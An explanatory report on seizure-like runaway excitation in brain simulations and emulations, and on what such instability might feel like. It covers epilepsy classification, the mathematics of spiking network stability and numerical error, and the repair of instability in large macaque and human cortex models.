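# Seizure-like instability in simulated brains and what it might feel like

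## What is a seizure, and why compare an unstable brain simulation to one?

An epileptic seizure is a short period in which many of the brain's neurons fire far more than usual, or far more in step, and so disturb what a person does, feels or perceives. Computer models of brain tissue can do something that looks similar. A simulated network starts at ordinary firing rates, but then its neurons excite one another more and more until they fire at rates that no healthy brain sustains. For the people who build such models, this is mostly a nuisance and a sign that some connection strength is wrong.

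Instability would be more than a technical problem if the model could feel anything. That possibility comes up with whole brain emulation, a proposed technology that nobody has yet achieved for a mammal. The news summary *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Anders Sandberg, who wrote about the ethics of emulation while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described the basic method as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail at some resolution, then constructing a software model from the scan. If such a model tipped into runaway firing, it might feel nothing, or terror, or something partial and strange.

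Epilepsy is a reasonable place to look for what an unstable brain simulation might feel like because of a rule that Sandberg (2014) proposed for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations*. His "principle of analogy" is to judge the treatment of an emulated animal by the treatment of the real one. He told Live Science, for its article *Uploading the Mind*, that nobody is likely to prove whether software can suffer, so he would assume that an emulated animal might well be as conscious as the original and treat it in ways that avoid pain. The rule extends naturally to runaway firing, because the nearest thing to it in a living brain is a seizure, and people, unlike mice, can often describe the seizures they have had.

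### Neurons, spikes and EEG

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Other neurons, often thousands of them, nudge the voltage across its membrane up or down through contacts called synapses. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse of about a millisecond, to the neurons it connects to. Input that makes the neuron more likely to fire is called excitation, and input that makes it less likely is called inhibition. After each spike, the neuron needs a moment to recover, which limits how fast it can fire.

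In the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, excitatory neurons outnumber inhibitory ones by roughly four to one, and many of their connections run to other excitatory neurons. One spike therefore tends to help produce more. Inhibition normally rises with excitation and limits total activity. If inhibition falls behind, activity can keep growing until something else stops it. This growth is called "runaway excitation." A spiking network is a computer model with the same elements, in which simulated neurons send spikes through excitatory and inhibitory connections.

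Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the summed effect of a very large number of neurons, which shows clearly only when they act roughly together. Seizures often appear as large rhythmic waves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, gives EEG little space because it cannot resolve the individual neurons and spikes that an emulation has to get right. Comparing a human seizure with an unstable simulation is awkward because the evidence is different. Neurologists know human seizures mainly from EEG, behaviour and what patients tell them, while the builders of a simulation can see every spike but usually have no behaviour or testimony to study.

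### Kinds of seizure

The International League Against Epilepsy, the worldwide professional body for the field, produced the current classification of seizures. Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues (2025), in *Updated classification of epileptic seizures*, developed it over seven rounds of voting, and each change needed more than two thirds of the votes. It has four main classes and 21 seizure types, down from 63 types in the 2017 version. Focal and generalized seizures are the two classes that matter here, while the other two, "unknown" and "unclassified", hold cases that doctors cannot yet place.

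A focal seizure begins in a network confined to one hemisphere. It may stay small or spread, sometimes to the other side. The person can often report what it was like, and neurologists call that experience an aura. Beniczky and colleagues give examples such as a sensation rising from the stomach, coloured dots and stripes on the left side of the visual field, and an intense feeling that familiar music is playing. They list emotions that can occur in a focal seizure, including fear, guilt, sadness, mirth and bliss. The list also includes auras that patients find indescribable.

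A generalized seizure begins at some point within a network that spans both hemispheres and rapidly engages that network. The name is a little misleading, because by the League's definition a generalized seizure does not involve the entire cortex, and it can start in one spot. The 2025 revision changed "generalized-onset seizure" to "generalized seizure" because studies had documented these local starts. Generalized seizures differ from focal seizures in the kind of network they start in and how fast they engage it.

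Absence seizures are the quiet form of generalized seizure. The person typically stops, stares for several seconds, and then carries on. They often blink or make other small movements, which is why the International League Against Epilepsy no longer classifies absence seizures as "nonmotor".

Tonic-clonic seizures are the convulsions most people picture when they hear the word epilepsy. The muscles on both sides of the body stiffen (the tonic phase) and then jerk (the clonic phase), with lengthening pauses between the jerks. Some of these seizures are generalized from the start. Others begin as focal seizures and spread, and in those the person's consciousness is first impaired and then lost. In one of the League's examples, an eight-year-old boy sees coloured dots and stripes on his left and can recall nothing after that. Witnesses see him turn his head to the left, stop responding, stiffen,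 and jerk in all his limbs.

### What doctors mean by consciousness

The League also classifies focal seizures by whether consciousness is preserved or impaired. Doctors judge this by the person's awareness and responsiveness. Awareness here means that the person can recall the seizure afterwards. Responsiveness means that they can react during it to questions and commands, such as "raise your arm". If either is impaired to any degree, the seizure counts as one with impaired consciousness. The League does not divide generalized seizures in this way.

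The definition is a compromise. The 2017 version used awareness alone as a stand-in for consciousness, and critics objected. Clinicians had also got into the habit of writing "impaired awareness" for patients who merely failed to respond, which was wrong by the League's own terms. But some epilepsy specialists doubted that consciousness belonged in the scheme at all, because it is so hard to assess reliably during a seizure. The compromise works in a clinic, where doctors can question the patient and perhaps a relative who saw what happened. However, both tests assess experience only indirectly, and a patient can fail either one while still having experiences.

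Arousal, experience, responsiveness and memory occur together in ordinary waking life, but epilepsy separates them in several ways. Arousal is wakefulness in the bodily sense, the state that circuits in the brainstem, thalamus and basal forebrain maintain in the cortex. A person has experience if there is anything it is like to be them at that moment. Responsiveness is the ability to react, and memory is what remains afterwards.

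During a seizure, a person can stay awake while other aspects of consciousness are impaired. Beniczky and colleagues warn that patients and families may need reminding of this, because the person's eyes can be open and they may be trying to interact. A dreaming person, by contrast, has vivid experiences while asleep and unresponsive.

Experience can continue when a person stops responding. The 25-year-old woman who has the feeling of familiar music has it for about thirty seconds at the start of her seizures. Witnesses report that she does not react to speech or touch during the seizures, but she hears people talking and realizes afterwards that she could not make out what they were saying. The League correctly classes her seizure under its rule as one with impaired consciousness, even though she plainly had an experience.

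People can also fail to respond during a seizure for reasons that have little to do with consciousness. The seizure can temporarily weaken their muscles (ictal paresis, where "ictal" means "during a seizure"), so that they understand a command but cannot carry it out. It can also leave them unable to understand language. The League tells doctors to rule out both, where they can, before concluding that an unresponsive patient has lost consciousness.

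A seizure can also impair memory alone. In isolated epileptic amnesia, the person may behave and answer normally during the seizure but not remember it later. A doctor who relied on the person's recall would conclude that they had lost consciousness, when perhaps they had only failed to form a memory.

A simulated brain would do badly on both clinical tests whether or not it was experiencing anything. Most models have no voice or hand to answer with, and a model with fixed connection strengths has no obvious way to store a lasting memory of what happened to it. A simulated brain's silence is therefore even weaker evidence of a lack of experience than a patient's silence.

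### Simulation and emulation

So far this report has used "simulation" and "emulation" almost interchangeably, as much of the literature does. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them, following a 2008 framework by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches its target's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it may not reproduce what causes those outputs inside the target. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

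Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

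If an emulation of an epileptic brain had a seizure, the same chain of causes would produce it as in the patient, at least down to the model's level of detail. A simulation might produce a burst of activity that looks right on a plot but arises in a quite different way. Patients' reports of what a seizure feels like are therefore much better evidence about the emulation than about the simulation.

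Existing models are a long way from that. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on criteria that include how accurate the wiring is, what share of the neurons is present, how many cell types there are, whether connections change with use, and how fully the model includes neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. No model scores highly on every criterion. The largest simulations approach the scale of the human brain only by simplifying the biology, and the researchers treat them as tests of feasibility. A model could meet their minimum for an emulation and still be inaccurate, because they measure faithfulness separately. Their survey doesn't cover consciousness or ethics.

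An "unstable emulation" could be either a good copy of a brain that is prone to seizures or an unfinished or faulty copy of a brain that is not. By the strict definition, the second is a failed attempt at an emulation, because a copy that falls into runaway excitation no longer matches its healthy original. The faulty copy seems more likely while the technology is being developed.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that develops an emulation named Emma and monitors her for states known to accompany pain in humans. They point out that for much of her training, Emma would be in states well outside the normal human range, which the neuroscience of the day might be unable to interpret. Some of these states might closely resemble a seizure, but the analogy with epilepsy gives much less guidance about any that are unlike anything that has happened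 in a human brain.

### The assumption, and three candidate answers

An unstable emulation can feel something only if emulations can be conscious. This report assumes that a sufficiently faithful one might be, which the evidence from epilepsy cannot establish. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a paper on the moral weight of copied minds, goes further and assumes that human emulations work and are conscious. It spends little time on the alternative because emulations without consciousness presumably have no ethical weight.

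According to Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the philosopher John Searle distinguished brains from programs by the brain's "biological causal powers". The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch deny that an emulation on a conventional digital computer would be conscious, because their theory ties consciousness to the machine's physical causal structure rather than the program it runs.

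Sandberg himself is unsure whether a simulated brain can feel anything. In a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, he asks modellers not to assume by default that "It is just a simulation, it cannot feel anything". He isn't much reassured when a model is small. One of the models he worries about, Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, had only 21 neurons in each region, but it joined many regions into a fairly complex network. He finds it in a sense more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a much larger model of cognition that solves problems with almost no body. He worries less about networks in which signals run only forwards, since many theories of consciousness require some kind of feedback. Brains are full of feedback, and so is any emulation of one. Feedback among excitatory neurons also lets activity grow out of control, so the models that are more likely to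 have experiences are among those that can become unstable.

Grant the assumption, and there are three candidates for what runaway excitation would be like from the inside.

Seizure-like instability in a simulated brain might not feel like anything. People lose consciousness during a tonic-clonic seizure, and if runaway firing affects an emulation the same way, its experience would stop until the firing ended.

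Seizure-like instability in a brain emulation might be terrifying. In some focal seizures, the electrical discharge itself causes fear, without any threat or thought of danger. Runaway activity in the corresponding circuits of an emulation could cause fear in the same way.

Or it might be something in between, a reduced or distorted experience such as hearing voices that carry no meaning, with no ability to respond and perhaps no memory afterwards. A single event could also involve more than one of these. The boy with the coloured dots, for example, can report an experience from the first moments of his seizure but none from the convulsion that follows.

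## How does a network of simulated neurons run away?

Whichever of those answers is right, firing rates in the model climb until something stops them. A few equations are enough to describe this. The simplest networks that run away leave out nearly all the biology of a neuron, which makes it easier to see which part of the wiring is responsible.

### The integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of an online textbook, derives it from two electrical facts about the membrane around a cell. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and charge slowly leaks through it, as through a resistor. Together these give an equation for the voltage $u$ across the membrane:

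$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{rest}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $I(t)$ is the incoming current, $R$ is the resistance of the membrane, and $u_{rest}$ is the voltage when there is no input. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away. Without further input, a disturbance fades to about 37% of its original size after one membrane time constant, $\tau_m$. In a typical neuron, $\tau_m$ is around 10 milliseconds, roughly ten times as long as a spike.

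This equation produces no spikes by itself, so the modeller adds a rule. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, sends it to the connected neurons, and resets the voltage to a lower value. In most versions, it then holds the voltage there for a short refractory period to represent the neuron's recovery time. The model ignores the shape of the spike because the spikes of any one neuron all look much the same.

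Brunel (2000), in *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons*, set the threshold 20 millivolts (mV) above rest, the reset value 10 mV above rest, the refractory period at 2 milliseconds and the membrane time constant at 20 milliseconds. With those values, a steady input that would hold the voltage at 15 mV above rest never causes a spike. One that would hold it at 25 mV makes the neuron fire at a calculated rate of about 42 spikes per second. At 100 mV the rate is about 230, and at 1,000 mV it is about 450. No input can push the rate past 500, because the neuron cannot fire again for 2 milliseconds after each spike. Firing close to that limit is called saturation.

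Input from other neurons arrives as thousands of small kicks at irregular times, so a neuron's voltage fluctuates. Even if its average input is a little below threshold, the neuron will still fire occasionally, when several kicks arrive together. These fluctuations can produce the irregular, low-rate firing often recorded in the cortex of awake animals.

### Rates that sustain themselves

A gain function gives a neuron's average firing rate for each level of input. For a single neuron in a dish, the experimenter chooses the input. In a network, much of the input comes from the network's own firing, so the rate appears on both sides of the equation:

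rate = gain(rate)

*The mean field approach for populations of spiking neurons* (La Camera, 2021) explains how to find the firing rates that a network can sustain. The method replaces the input each neuron receives with the average input, which works well when each neuron has many connections and the others fire more or less independently. If the neurons are identical, one equation then describes the whole population. We can then choose a firing rate, calculate the input it would create, and find how fast the neurons would fire in response. The network can keep firing at the chosen rate if the two rates match, but not if, for example, 5 spikes per second would lead to 7.

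To stay at a solution, the network must also return to it after small disturbances. Suppose that 5 spikes per second solves the equation, and a chance fluctuation lifts the rate to 6. If the slope of the gain function is 0.5 at that point, the extra activity shrinks from 1 spike per second to 0.5 to 0.25, and the network settles back to 5. If the slope is 1.5, the extra activity grows from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, and the rate moves further from 5. So a solution is stable when the slope there is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1.

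An S-shaped gain function can meet this condition at two different rates. La Camera gives an example with 1,000 very simple neurons that all excite one another. At a coupling strength of 1.2, the equation has two stable solutions, at 17% and 83% of the neurons' maximum firing rate, and an unstable one between them. With coupling below 1.16 or above 1.3, it has only one solution. When La Camera started the network in its low state and gave it a temporary extra input, the network switched to the high state and stayed there after the input ended.

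He presents this as a model of short-term memory, in which continued firing represents a stimulus that is no longer present. Having two stable states is therefore not necessarily a fault, and the same mathematics describes both a useful memory and a runaway. Whether a high state is pathological depends on how high the firing rate is and how much of the network takes part.

### An excitatory network with two stable states

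*Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) shows the same thing in integrate-and-fire neurons. Its simplest network is a single population of excitatory neurons that connect to one another, with no inhibition. External sources, which stand for the rest of the brain, also send them spikes at random times.

When the external sources fire slowly, the network has one stable state, with low activity. As their firing rate rises, a stable state with high activity and an unstable state between the high and low ones appear together. Over a range of rates, the network can stay in either stable state. If the rate rises further, the low state becomes unstable and only the high one remains stable.

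The low and high states both come from the shape of the gain function. At low input, most neurons sit below threshold, so a little more input makes little difference. The curve steepens near the threshold, then flattens again at higher input, where the leak hardly matters because the neuron refills faster than it drains. A neuron model without the leak lacks this bend, which Schuecker and colleagues point out a network needs to have two stable states. The refractory period only matters at very high input, so a network can settle into a high-activity state some way below saturation.

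A stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the network returns to that state. In a network with a single population, the unstable solution marks the edge of the basin. If a fluctuation lifts the firing rate past that edge, the network's own excitation carries it up to the high state. Otherwise, the network falls back to the low state.

The low state's basin can shrink while its firing rate barely changes. The network of Schuecker and colleagues had both stable states when each external source fired at 160 spikes per second. Raising this to 161 increased the low state's firing rate only slightly, but moved the unstable solution closer to it. Someone who checked only the average rate would have seen little reason to worry. The usual mathematical test of stability would not have helped either, because it covers only infinitesimally small disturbances, and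 the low state still survived those. But a network of spiking neurons keeps fluctuating around its stable state, and the smaller the basin, the sooner a fluctuation is likely to be large enough to carry the network out of it.

Once the network is in the high state, it stays there even after the fluctuation that put it there ends. Living neurons have processes that can interrupt extreme firing, including depletion of the ions that drive it and depolarization block, in which a neuron is too strongly excited to spike. The basic integrate-and-fire neuron has neither, so in principle it can fire near its maximum rate for as long as the program runs.

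### How inhibition changes the feedback

Runaway seems almost inevitable in a purely excitatory network. Brunel studied networks that also have inhibitory neurons, in the same proportion as the cortex. The network he simulated had 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory neurons. Each neuron received input from 1,000 of the excitatory neurons and 250 of the inhibitory ones, chosen at random, and from 1,000 excitatory connections from outside the network. Each excitatory spike raised the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.1 mV, and each inhibitory spike lowered it by $g$ times as much, where $g$ is a number the modeller can vary.

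Suppose that every neuron in the network fires at 10 spikes per second. Each kick to the voltage fades with the membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds, so its average effect is the same as if it lasted at full size for 20 milliseconds and then vanished. The average push from excitation inside the network is then:

1,000 inputs × 0.1 mV × 10 per second × 0.02 seconds = +20 mV

The pull from inhibition depends on $g$. If $g$ is 5, each inhibitory spike lowers the voltage by 0.5 mV, and the same calculation gives a downward pull of 250 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.02 = 25 mV. If $g$ is 3, the pull is 15 mV. The network's net effect on each neuron is therefore -5 mV when $g$ is 5 and +5 mV when $g$ is 3. Excitation and inhibition cancel at $g$ = 4, because there are four times as many excitatory inputs, so each inhibitory input has to be four times as strong.

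The sign of the net input matters more than its size. At $g$ = 5, a rise in activity from 10 to 20 spikes per second doubles the net inhibition to 10 mV, which pushes the rate back down. At $g$ = 3, the same rise doubles the net excitation to 10 mV, which pushes the rate up further. Weakening the inhibitory connections therefore turns negative feedback into positive feedback without changing the neurons or the wiring diagram.

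The same sums give the approximate firing rate at which the stable network will settle. In one of Brunel's simulations, each external input fired at 20 spikes per second, which by itself would hold the voltage at 40 mV, or 20 mV above threshold. With $g$ = 5, the network supplies 5 mV of net inhibition for every 10 spikes per second, so it must fire at about 40 spikes per second to cancel the extra 20 mV. Brunel's full theory predicts 38.0, and the simulated neurons fired irregularly at 37.7.

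When he lowered $g$ to 3 and kept the external input the same, the neurons fired regularly at high rates, almost all in step. His approximate formula for a high-activity state gives about 300 spikes per second for these values and about 450 without any inhibition. Inhibition that is too weak to prevent a runaway can therefore still limit how fast the neurons fire.

A network with too little inhibition may not run away at once. In Brunel's theory, when the external input is weak and $g$ is below 4, the network has two stable states, one near saturation and one almost silent, so it could stay almost silent until a disturbance pushed it out of that state. Schuecker and colleagues found a related problem in their large model of macaque visual cortex. Some layers were too quiet, and the extra input meant to correct this could tip the model into a high-activity state.

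Strong inhibition can cause a different kind of instability, because spikes take time to travel and inhibition therefore arrives slightly late. When activity rises, the inhibition it causes pushes it down a moment later. The inhibition then fades, and activity rises again. With $g$ = 6 and strong external input, the overall activity of Brunel's network oscillated about 180 times a second, while each neuron fired irregularly at about 60 spikes per second. The steady state had become mathematically unstable, but activity did not run away. A network described as "unstable" may therefore be oscillating, without the runaway excitation that might resemble a seizure.

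### How quickly activity can grow

Positive feedback compounds, so even a small imbalance can make a network run away. Suppose, as an illustration not drawn from any particular model, that activity grows by 10% every 5 milliseconds. A firing rate of 5 spikes per second would then increase a hundredfold, to 500, in a little over 48 steps ($1.1^{48}$ is about 97), or roughly a quarter of a second.

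Most of the increase comes at the end. After 100 milliseconds the neurons fire at about 34 spikes per second, which would not be unusual in a busy patch of cortex. After 200 milliseconds they fire at about 226. With growth of 5% per step, the whole process would take nearly half a second, and with 20% about an eighth of a second. Activity in a real network would not grow so evenly, because the slope of the gain function changes with the firing rate. Growth slows as the neurons approach their maximum rate, so the last part of the increase would take longer than this calculation suggests.

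### When two stable networks destabilize each other

A builder can't ensure that a brain model will be stable by testing each piece separately before joining them. Schuecker and colleagues note that a network with enough inhibition of its own has only one stable state. But two such networks joined by strong enough excitatory connections in both directions can have two stable states, one of them with high activity.

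Connecting two copies of Brunel's network with $g$ = 5 can create positive feedback, even though each is stable alone and nothing inside either one changes. At 10 spikes per second, the connections inside each copy have a net effect of -5 mV on its neurons. If both copies fire at this rate and each neuron also receives 250 excitatory inputs of 0.1 mV from the other copy, these add 5 mV and bring the net effect to zero. With 400 inputs, they add 8 mV, and the net effect becomes +3 mV. A rise in firing in one network then increases firing in the other, which further excites the first.

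This sum is only illustrative, because it assumes that the new inputs reach excitatory and inhibitory neurons alike and that activity in both networks rises and falls together. Connections that mainly reached inhibitory neurons could have the opposite effect. But it is realistic to assume that long connections are excitatory. Schuecker and colleagues allow no inhibitory connections between areas of their cortical model, because anatomists have found that the vast majority of long-range connections in the cortex are excitatory. Most inhibition is local, so each area can restrain its own neurons, but excitation can still travel in a loop through several areas.

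An emulation built area by area could therefore work well until one more connection between areas makes it unstable. The fault would be hard to find, because recordings from either area with the link cut would look normal.

### Numerical error that looks like instability

The runaway activity described so far comes from the equations. A computer solves those equations only approximately, in small time steps, and the approximation can produce wild activity that the exact solution would not have.

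The simplest way to take a step is Euler's method, in which the program calculates how fast a quantity is changing and updates it as if that rate held for the whole step. For example, synaptic currents in the model of Schuecker and colleagues fade with a time constant of 0.5 milliseconds. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, Euler's method multiplies such a current by 0.8 at each step, close to the correct value of about 0.82. With a step of 1 millisecond, it multiplies the current by -1, so the current flips between positive and negative and never fades. With a step of 1.2 milliseconds, it multiplies the current by -1.4, so the current grows without limit. This growth doesn't require an excitatory loop and would occur even in a single neuron with no connections.

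Schuecker and colleagues avoided this problem by using steps of 0.1 milliseconds and a method called exact integration. The integrate-and-fire equations have an exact solution between spikes, so the program can multiply the current by its exact decay factor instead of estimating it. The current then fades at any step size.

Other errors affect when neurons fire. A program that checks the voltage only at the end of each step may record a spike late, or miss one if the voltage crosses the threshold only briefly. For a single neuron with noisy input, according to *Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama* (2026), the error typically shrinks only as the fourth root of the step length. Halving the error would therefore require steps one sixteenth as long. Mathematicians still have few rigorous error estimates for whole networks, according to the same paper.

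More elaborate neurons can be harder to simulate. *On the simulation of nonlinear bidimensional spiking neuron models* (2010) examines neurons whose voltage shoots up as they spike and which have a second variable for adaptation, a neuron's slower adjustment to its own recent firing. With a fixed time step, a small error in the timing of a spike can cause a large error in the adaptation variable. That error carries over into the next spike, so errors build up over a train of spikes. Adaptation can help keep a network out of a high-activity state, so too coarse a time step could weaken this protection against runaway activity.

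Coarse time steps may also lengthen the delay before inhibition arrives. In Brunel's theory, raising this delay from 1.5 to 3 milliseconds lowers the frequency of the fast oscillation from 167 to 83 cycles per second. A program with 3-millisecond steps that rounded delays up to the next whole step would lengthen the delay this much by accident.

If an emulation can feel anything, the source of the error might make no difference to what it felt at the time, because the program would still have computed the mistaken spikes. But the people trying to repair it need to know the source, because weakening a connection is the wrong fix for a badly chosen time step.

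If the runaway disappears when the model is run again with a much smaller time step, the step was probably the cause. Average firing rates are a better basis for comparing the two runs than individual spikes, because tiny differences can change the timing of many later spikes even when both runs are sound. A network near the edge of its basin of attraction may also run away in one simulation and not in the next by chance, so the test needs several runs at each step size, with different random input.

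An independent calculation is better evidence. Schuecker and colleagues used the equation rate = gain(rate) to predict the stable states of their cortical model without simulating any spikes, and they found both the low-activity and high-activity states that appeared in the simulation. The predicted rates in the high state were slightly off because the theory assumes that neurons fire at random times, while saturated neurons fire at regular intervals. But the calculation cannot contain errors from misplaced spikes, so the high state in their model is unlikely to be a product of the time step.

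## Which large brain simulations have become unstable?

The macaque model with the calculated high-activity state is also the best-documented case of runaway excitation in a large brain simulation. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) describes the full version, which represents 32 areas of the monkey's cortex involved in vision, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Members of the same group, based largely at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, have since built a similar model of human cortex. There is less evidence about other large models, and some of it concerns how the builders avoided runaway activity.

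### The macaque model before its repair

Each area in the model is a one-square-millimetre patch of cortex with as many neurons and synapses as a real patch of that size. The patch of primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, has about 198,000 neurons. Most patches have four layers, numbered 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 from the surface down, and each layer has an excitatory and an inhibitory population. One area lacks layer 4, so there are 254 populations in all. Random spikes stand in for the rest of the brain and supply about 35% of each neuron's inputs. All the neurons are the same simple integrate-and-fire type, which lets the modellers study how the connections shape activity.

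In the first simulations, the upper layers fired at realistic rates, but the excitatory neurons in layers 5 and 6 were almost silent in most areas. Schuecker and colleagues report an average of 0.09 spikes per second for layer 5 and 0.00002 for layer 6, which is about one spike per neuron every 14 hours. These neurons are much more active in recordings from animals.

To make the quiet layers more active, the modellers increased the outside input to layer 5 by 12.5% and to layer 6 by about 42%. Nearly every population in the model then fired at excessive rates, including those that had received no extra input. The neurons fired regularly and largely in step. Even an increase of a few percent could cause this state. Schmidt and colleagues found that each simulation settled into either the low-activity or the high-activity state within about a tenth of a second.

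### How the modellers found which connections to change

Weakening excitation everywhere would have stopped the runaway activity, but it would also have made the quiet layers even quieter. The modellers needed to raise the firing rate of the low-activity state without shrinking its basin of attraction.

In a network with a single excitatory population, this takes only one line of algebra. Suppose each neuron has $K$ inputs from inside the network and $K$ from outside, all equally strong. If each outside source fires faster by $\delta\nu_{ext}$, the modeller can compensate by changing the number of internal inputs by

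$$\delta K = -K\,\frac{\delta\nu_{ext}}{\nu^*}$$

where $\nu^*$ is the firing rate at the unstable solution, the edge of the basin. For example, if the outside sources speed up by 1 spike per second and the edge lies at 50 spikes per second, the modeller removes 2% of the internal inputs. A network firing at 50 spikes per second then loses exactly as much input as it gains, so the edge stays where it was. If the low state is at 5 spikes per second, the lost connections carried only a tenth as much, so neurons in that state receive more input overall and fire faster.

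With 254 populations, the edge is a surface in a 254-dimensional space rather than a single firing rate. Trial and error would have been slow, since one second of simulated activity took about 12 minutes on 1,024 nodes of a supercomputer. Schuecker and colleagues instead used the equations for average firing rates, but the usual method of solving them finds only the stable states.

They got round this by starting the equations from complete silence and varying the extra drive. At about 0.77% extra, they found two values of the drive factor that differed only in the ninth decimal place. The network ended in the low state with the smaller value and in the high state with the larger one. In both cases, activity had to pass very close to the edge and slowed down there, much as a ball rolled almost to the top of a hill nearly stops before going down one side or the other. The point where activity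 changed most slowly gave the modellers a good estimate of an unstable solution.

Next, they calculated how a small rise in each population's firing would affect every other population at that point. They separated these effects into eigenmodes, patterns of activity that grow or shrink as a whole. Only one pattern grew. Its eigenvalue was above 1, which is equivalent to a gain slope above 1 in a single population. The pattern was concentrated in the excitatory neurons of layers 4 and 5 in two frontal areas, the frontal eye field and area 46, which excite each other in a loop.

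Schuecker and colleagues then changed only the connections that contributed to this pattern, just enough to move the unstable solution back to its old position. This changed the average number of incoming connections by 2.3%. They repeated this for three more unstable solutions, mainly weakening connections from layer 5 across many areas. Throughout, they allowed no changes that contradicted basic anatomy, such as adding connections from layer 4 to other areas.

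Together, the four rounds changed the total number of incoming connections by 11.3% on average. The network could then receive the 12.5% extra drive without runaway activity. The modellers could even reduce inhibitory synapses from 16 to 11 times the strength of excitatory ones. With these changes, average firing rates were 3.0 spikes per second in layer 5 and 0.4 in layer 6, and every population stayed between 0.05 and 30 spikes per second.

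### What the repair says about real cortex

The changes were small compared with the variation in the anatomical data. Connection probabilities within areas changed by 9% on average, while the experimental measurements behind them vary by about 30%. Connections between areas changed by an average of 1.34 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a variation of 2.17 between individual animals. The repair removed 35 of the 603 connections between areas, most of which had weak support. In the main database, 83% of the removed connections rest on a single injection of tracer, a dye used to follow nerve fibres, compared with 59% of all connections. Errors were also likely in layer 5, because the data on local wiring included only two reconstructed excitatory cells from that layer.

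The anatomical data were therefore compatible with both a stable network and one with runaway activity. The modellers chose the stable one because a healthy cortex is neither silent nor saturated. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it doesn't show that the frontal eye field and area 46 are less strongly connected in a monkey than anatomists had thought. Schuecker and colleagues suggest another explanation, that parts of the brain outside the model stabilize these two areas. Living neurons also have protections that the model leaves out, such as adaptation and synapses that weaken temporarily with use. Changing the wiring can make up for a missing protection, so the fact that it stabilized the model doesn't show whether the original wiring or a missing protection caused the instability.

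### The repaired model can still run away

Schmidt and colleagues next had to choose the strength of the synapses between areas, which nobody had measured comprehensively. When these were as strong as the synapses within areas, the network was stable, with firing rates between 0.05 and 11 spikes per second, but the areas had little influence on one another. The modellers therefore multiplied the strength of the synapses between areas by a scaling factor for those onto excitatory neurons, and by twice that factor for those onto inhibitory neurons.

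At a factor of 2 or more, the network eventually entered the high-activity state. At 1.9 it did not in 100 seconds of simulated time, although bursts of activity lasting up to several seconds spread from area to area. At 2.1 the low-activity state was still stable against small disturbances by the usual test, but its basin of attraction had shrunk.

The model also resembled a real monkey most closely near the point of runaway. Schmidt and colleagues compared simulations at factors of 1, 1.9 and 2.5 with recordings from 140 neurons in a lightly anaesthetized macaque. At 1.9, the firing rhythms matched the recordings far better than at the other two settings. The correlations between areas also best matched those in monkeys' brain scans at intermediate strengths, and matched them less well from 2 upwards.

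So a modeller who tunes for realism may end up close to instability, since 2 is only about 5% higher than 1.9. This is weaker evidence that real cortex operates that close to instability. Schmidt and colleagues chose 1.9 partly because the model was still stable enough to use, and they compared firing rhythms at only three widely spaced settings.

A different design may not have to operate so close to instability. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that grew out of one influential model of local cortex. It describes a refined macaque model that divides each layer into clusters of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with excitation and inhibition more closely balanced within each cluster. All areas in this version have plausible firing rates, whereas some populations in the 2018 model were still almost silent or fired excessively.

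### The human model

*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to one hemisphere of the human brain. The model has 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses across 34 areas, each again modelled as a patch of one square millimetre. In the basic version, where synapses between areas are as strong as local ones, neurons fire irregularly at low rates, and some excitatory populations fire very little.

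According to Plesser and colleagues, this version did not need the kind of repair that the macaque model did. That is somewhat surprising, because Pronold and colleagues also strengthened the external input to the excitatory neurons of layers 5 and 6, by 5% and 15%. Changes of roughly this size had tipped the unrepaired macaque model into its high state. Several differences between the models could explain this. For example, in the human model, the rule for local wiring gives thin layers fewer outgoing synapses, and long-range connections onto inhibitory neurons are strengthened from the start.

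The human model became less predictable when the modellers strengthened the connections between areas to match data from people. At around 2.5 times the basic strength, some simulations started with high activity and then settled into a lower state. In others, activity stayed higher or lower for the whole run, depending only on the random seed, the number that determines the program's "random" choices. Pronold and colleagues discarded the first 2.5 seconds of each run to exclude the temporary high activity.

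Pronold and colleagues chose 2.5 as the best-fitting strength because the model resembled human data well on most measures at that value. The match to recorded firing improved abruptly there, which suggests that the network had changed state rather than gradually become more realistic. Even in this version, some areas fired at low rates with brief bursts, while most populations in primary visual cortex fired at high rates. Plesser and colleagues summarize the model as matching the data in a stable low-rate state. This summary fits the basic version well, but Pronold and colleagues report more mixed behavior in individual runs of the best-fitting version.

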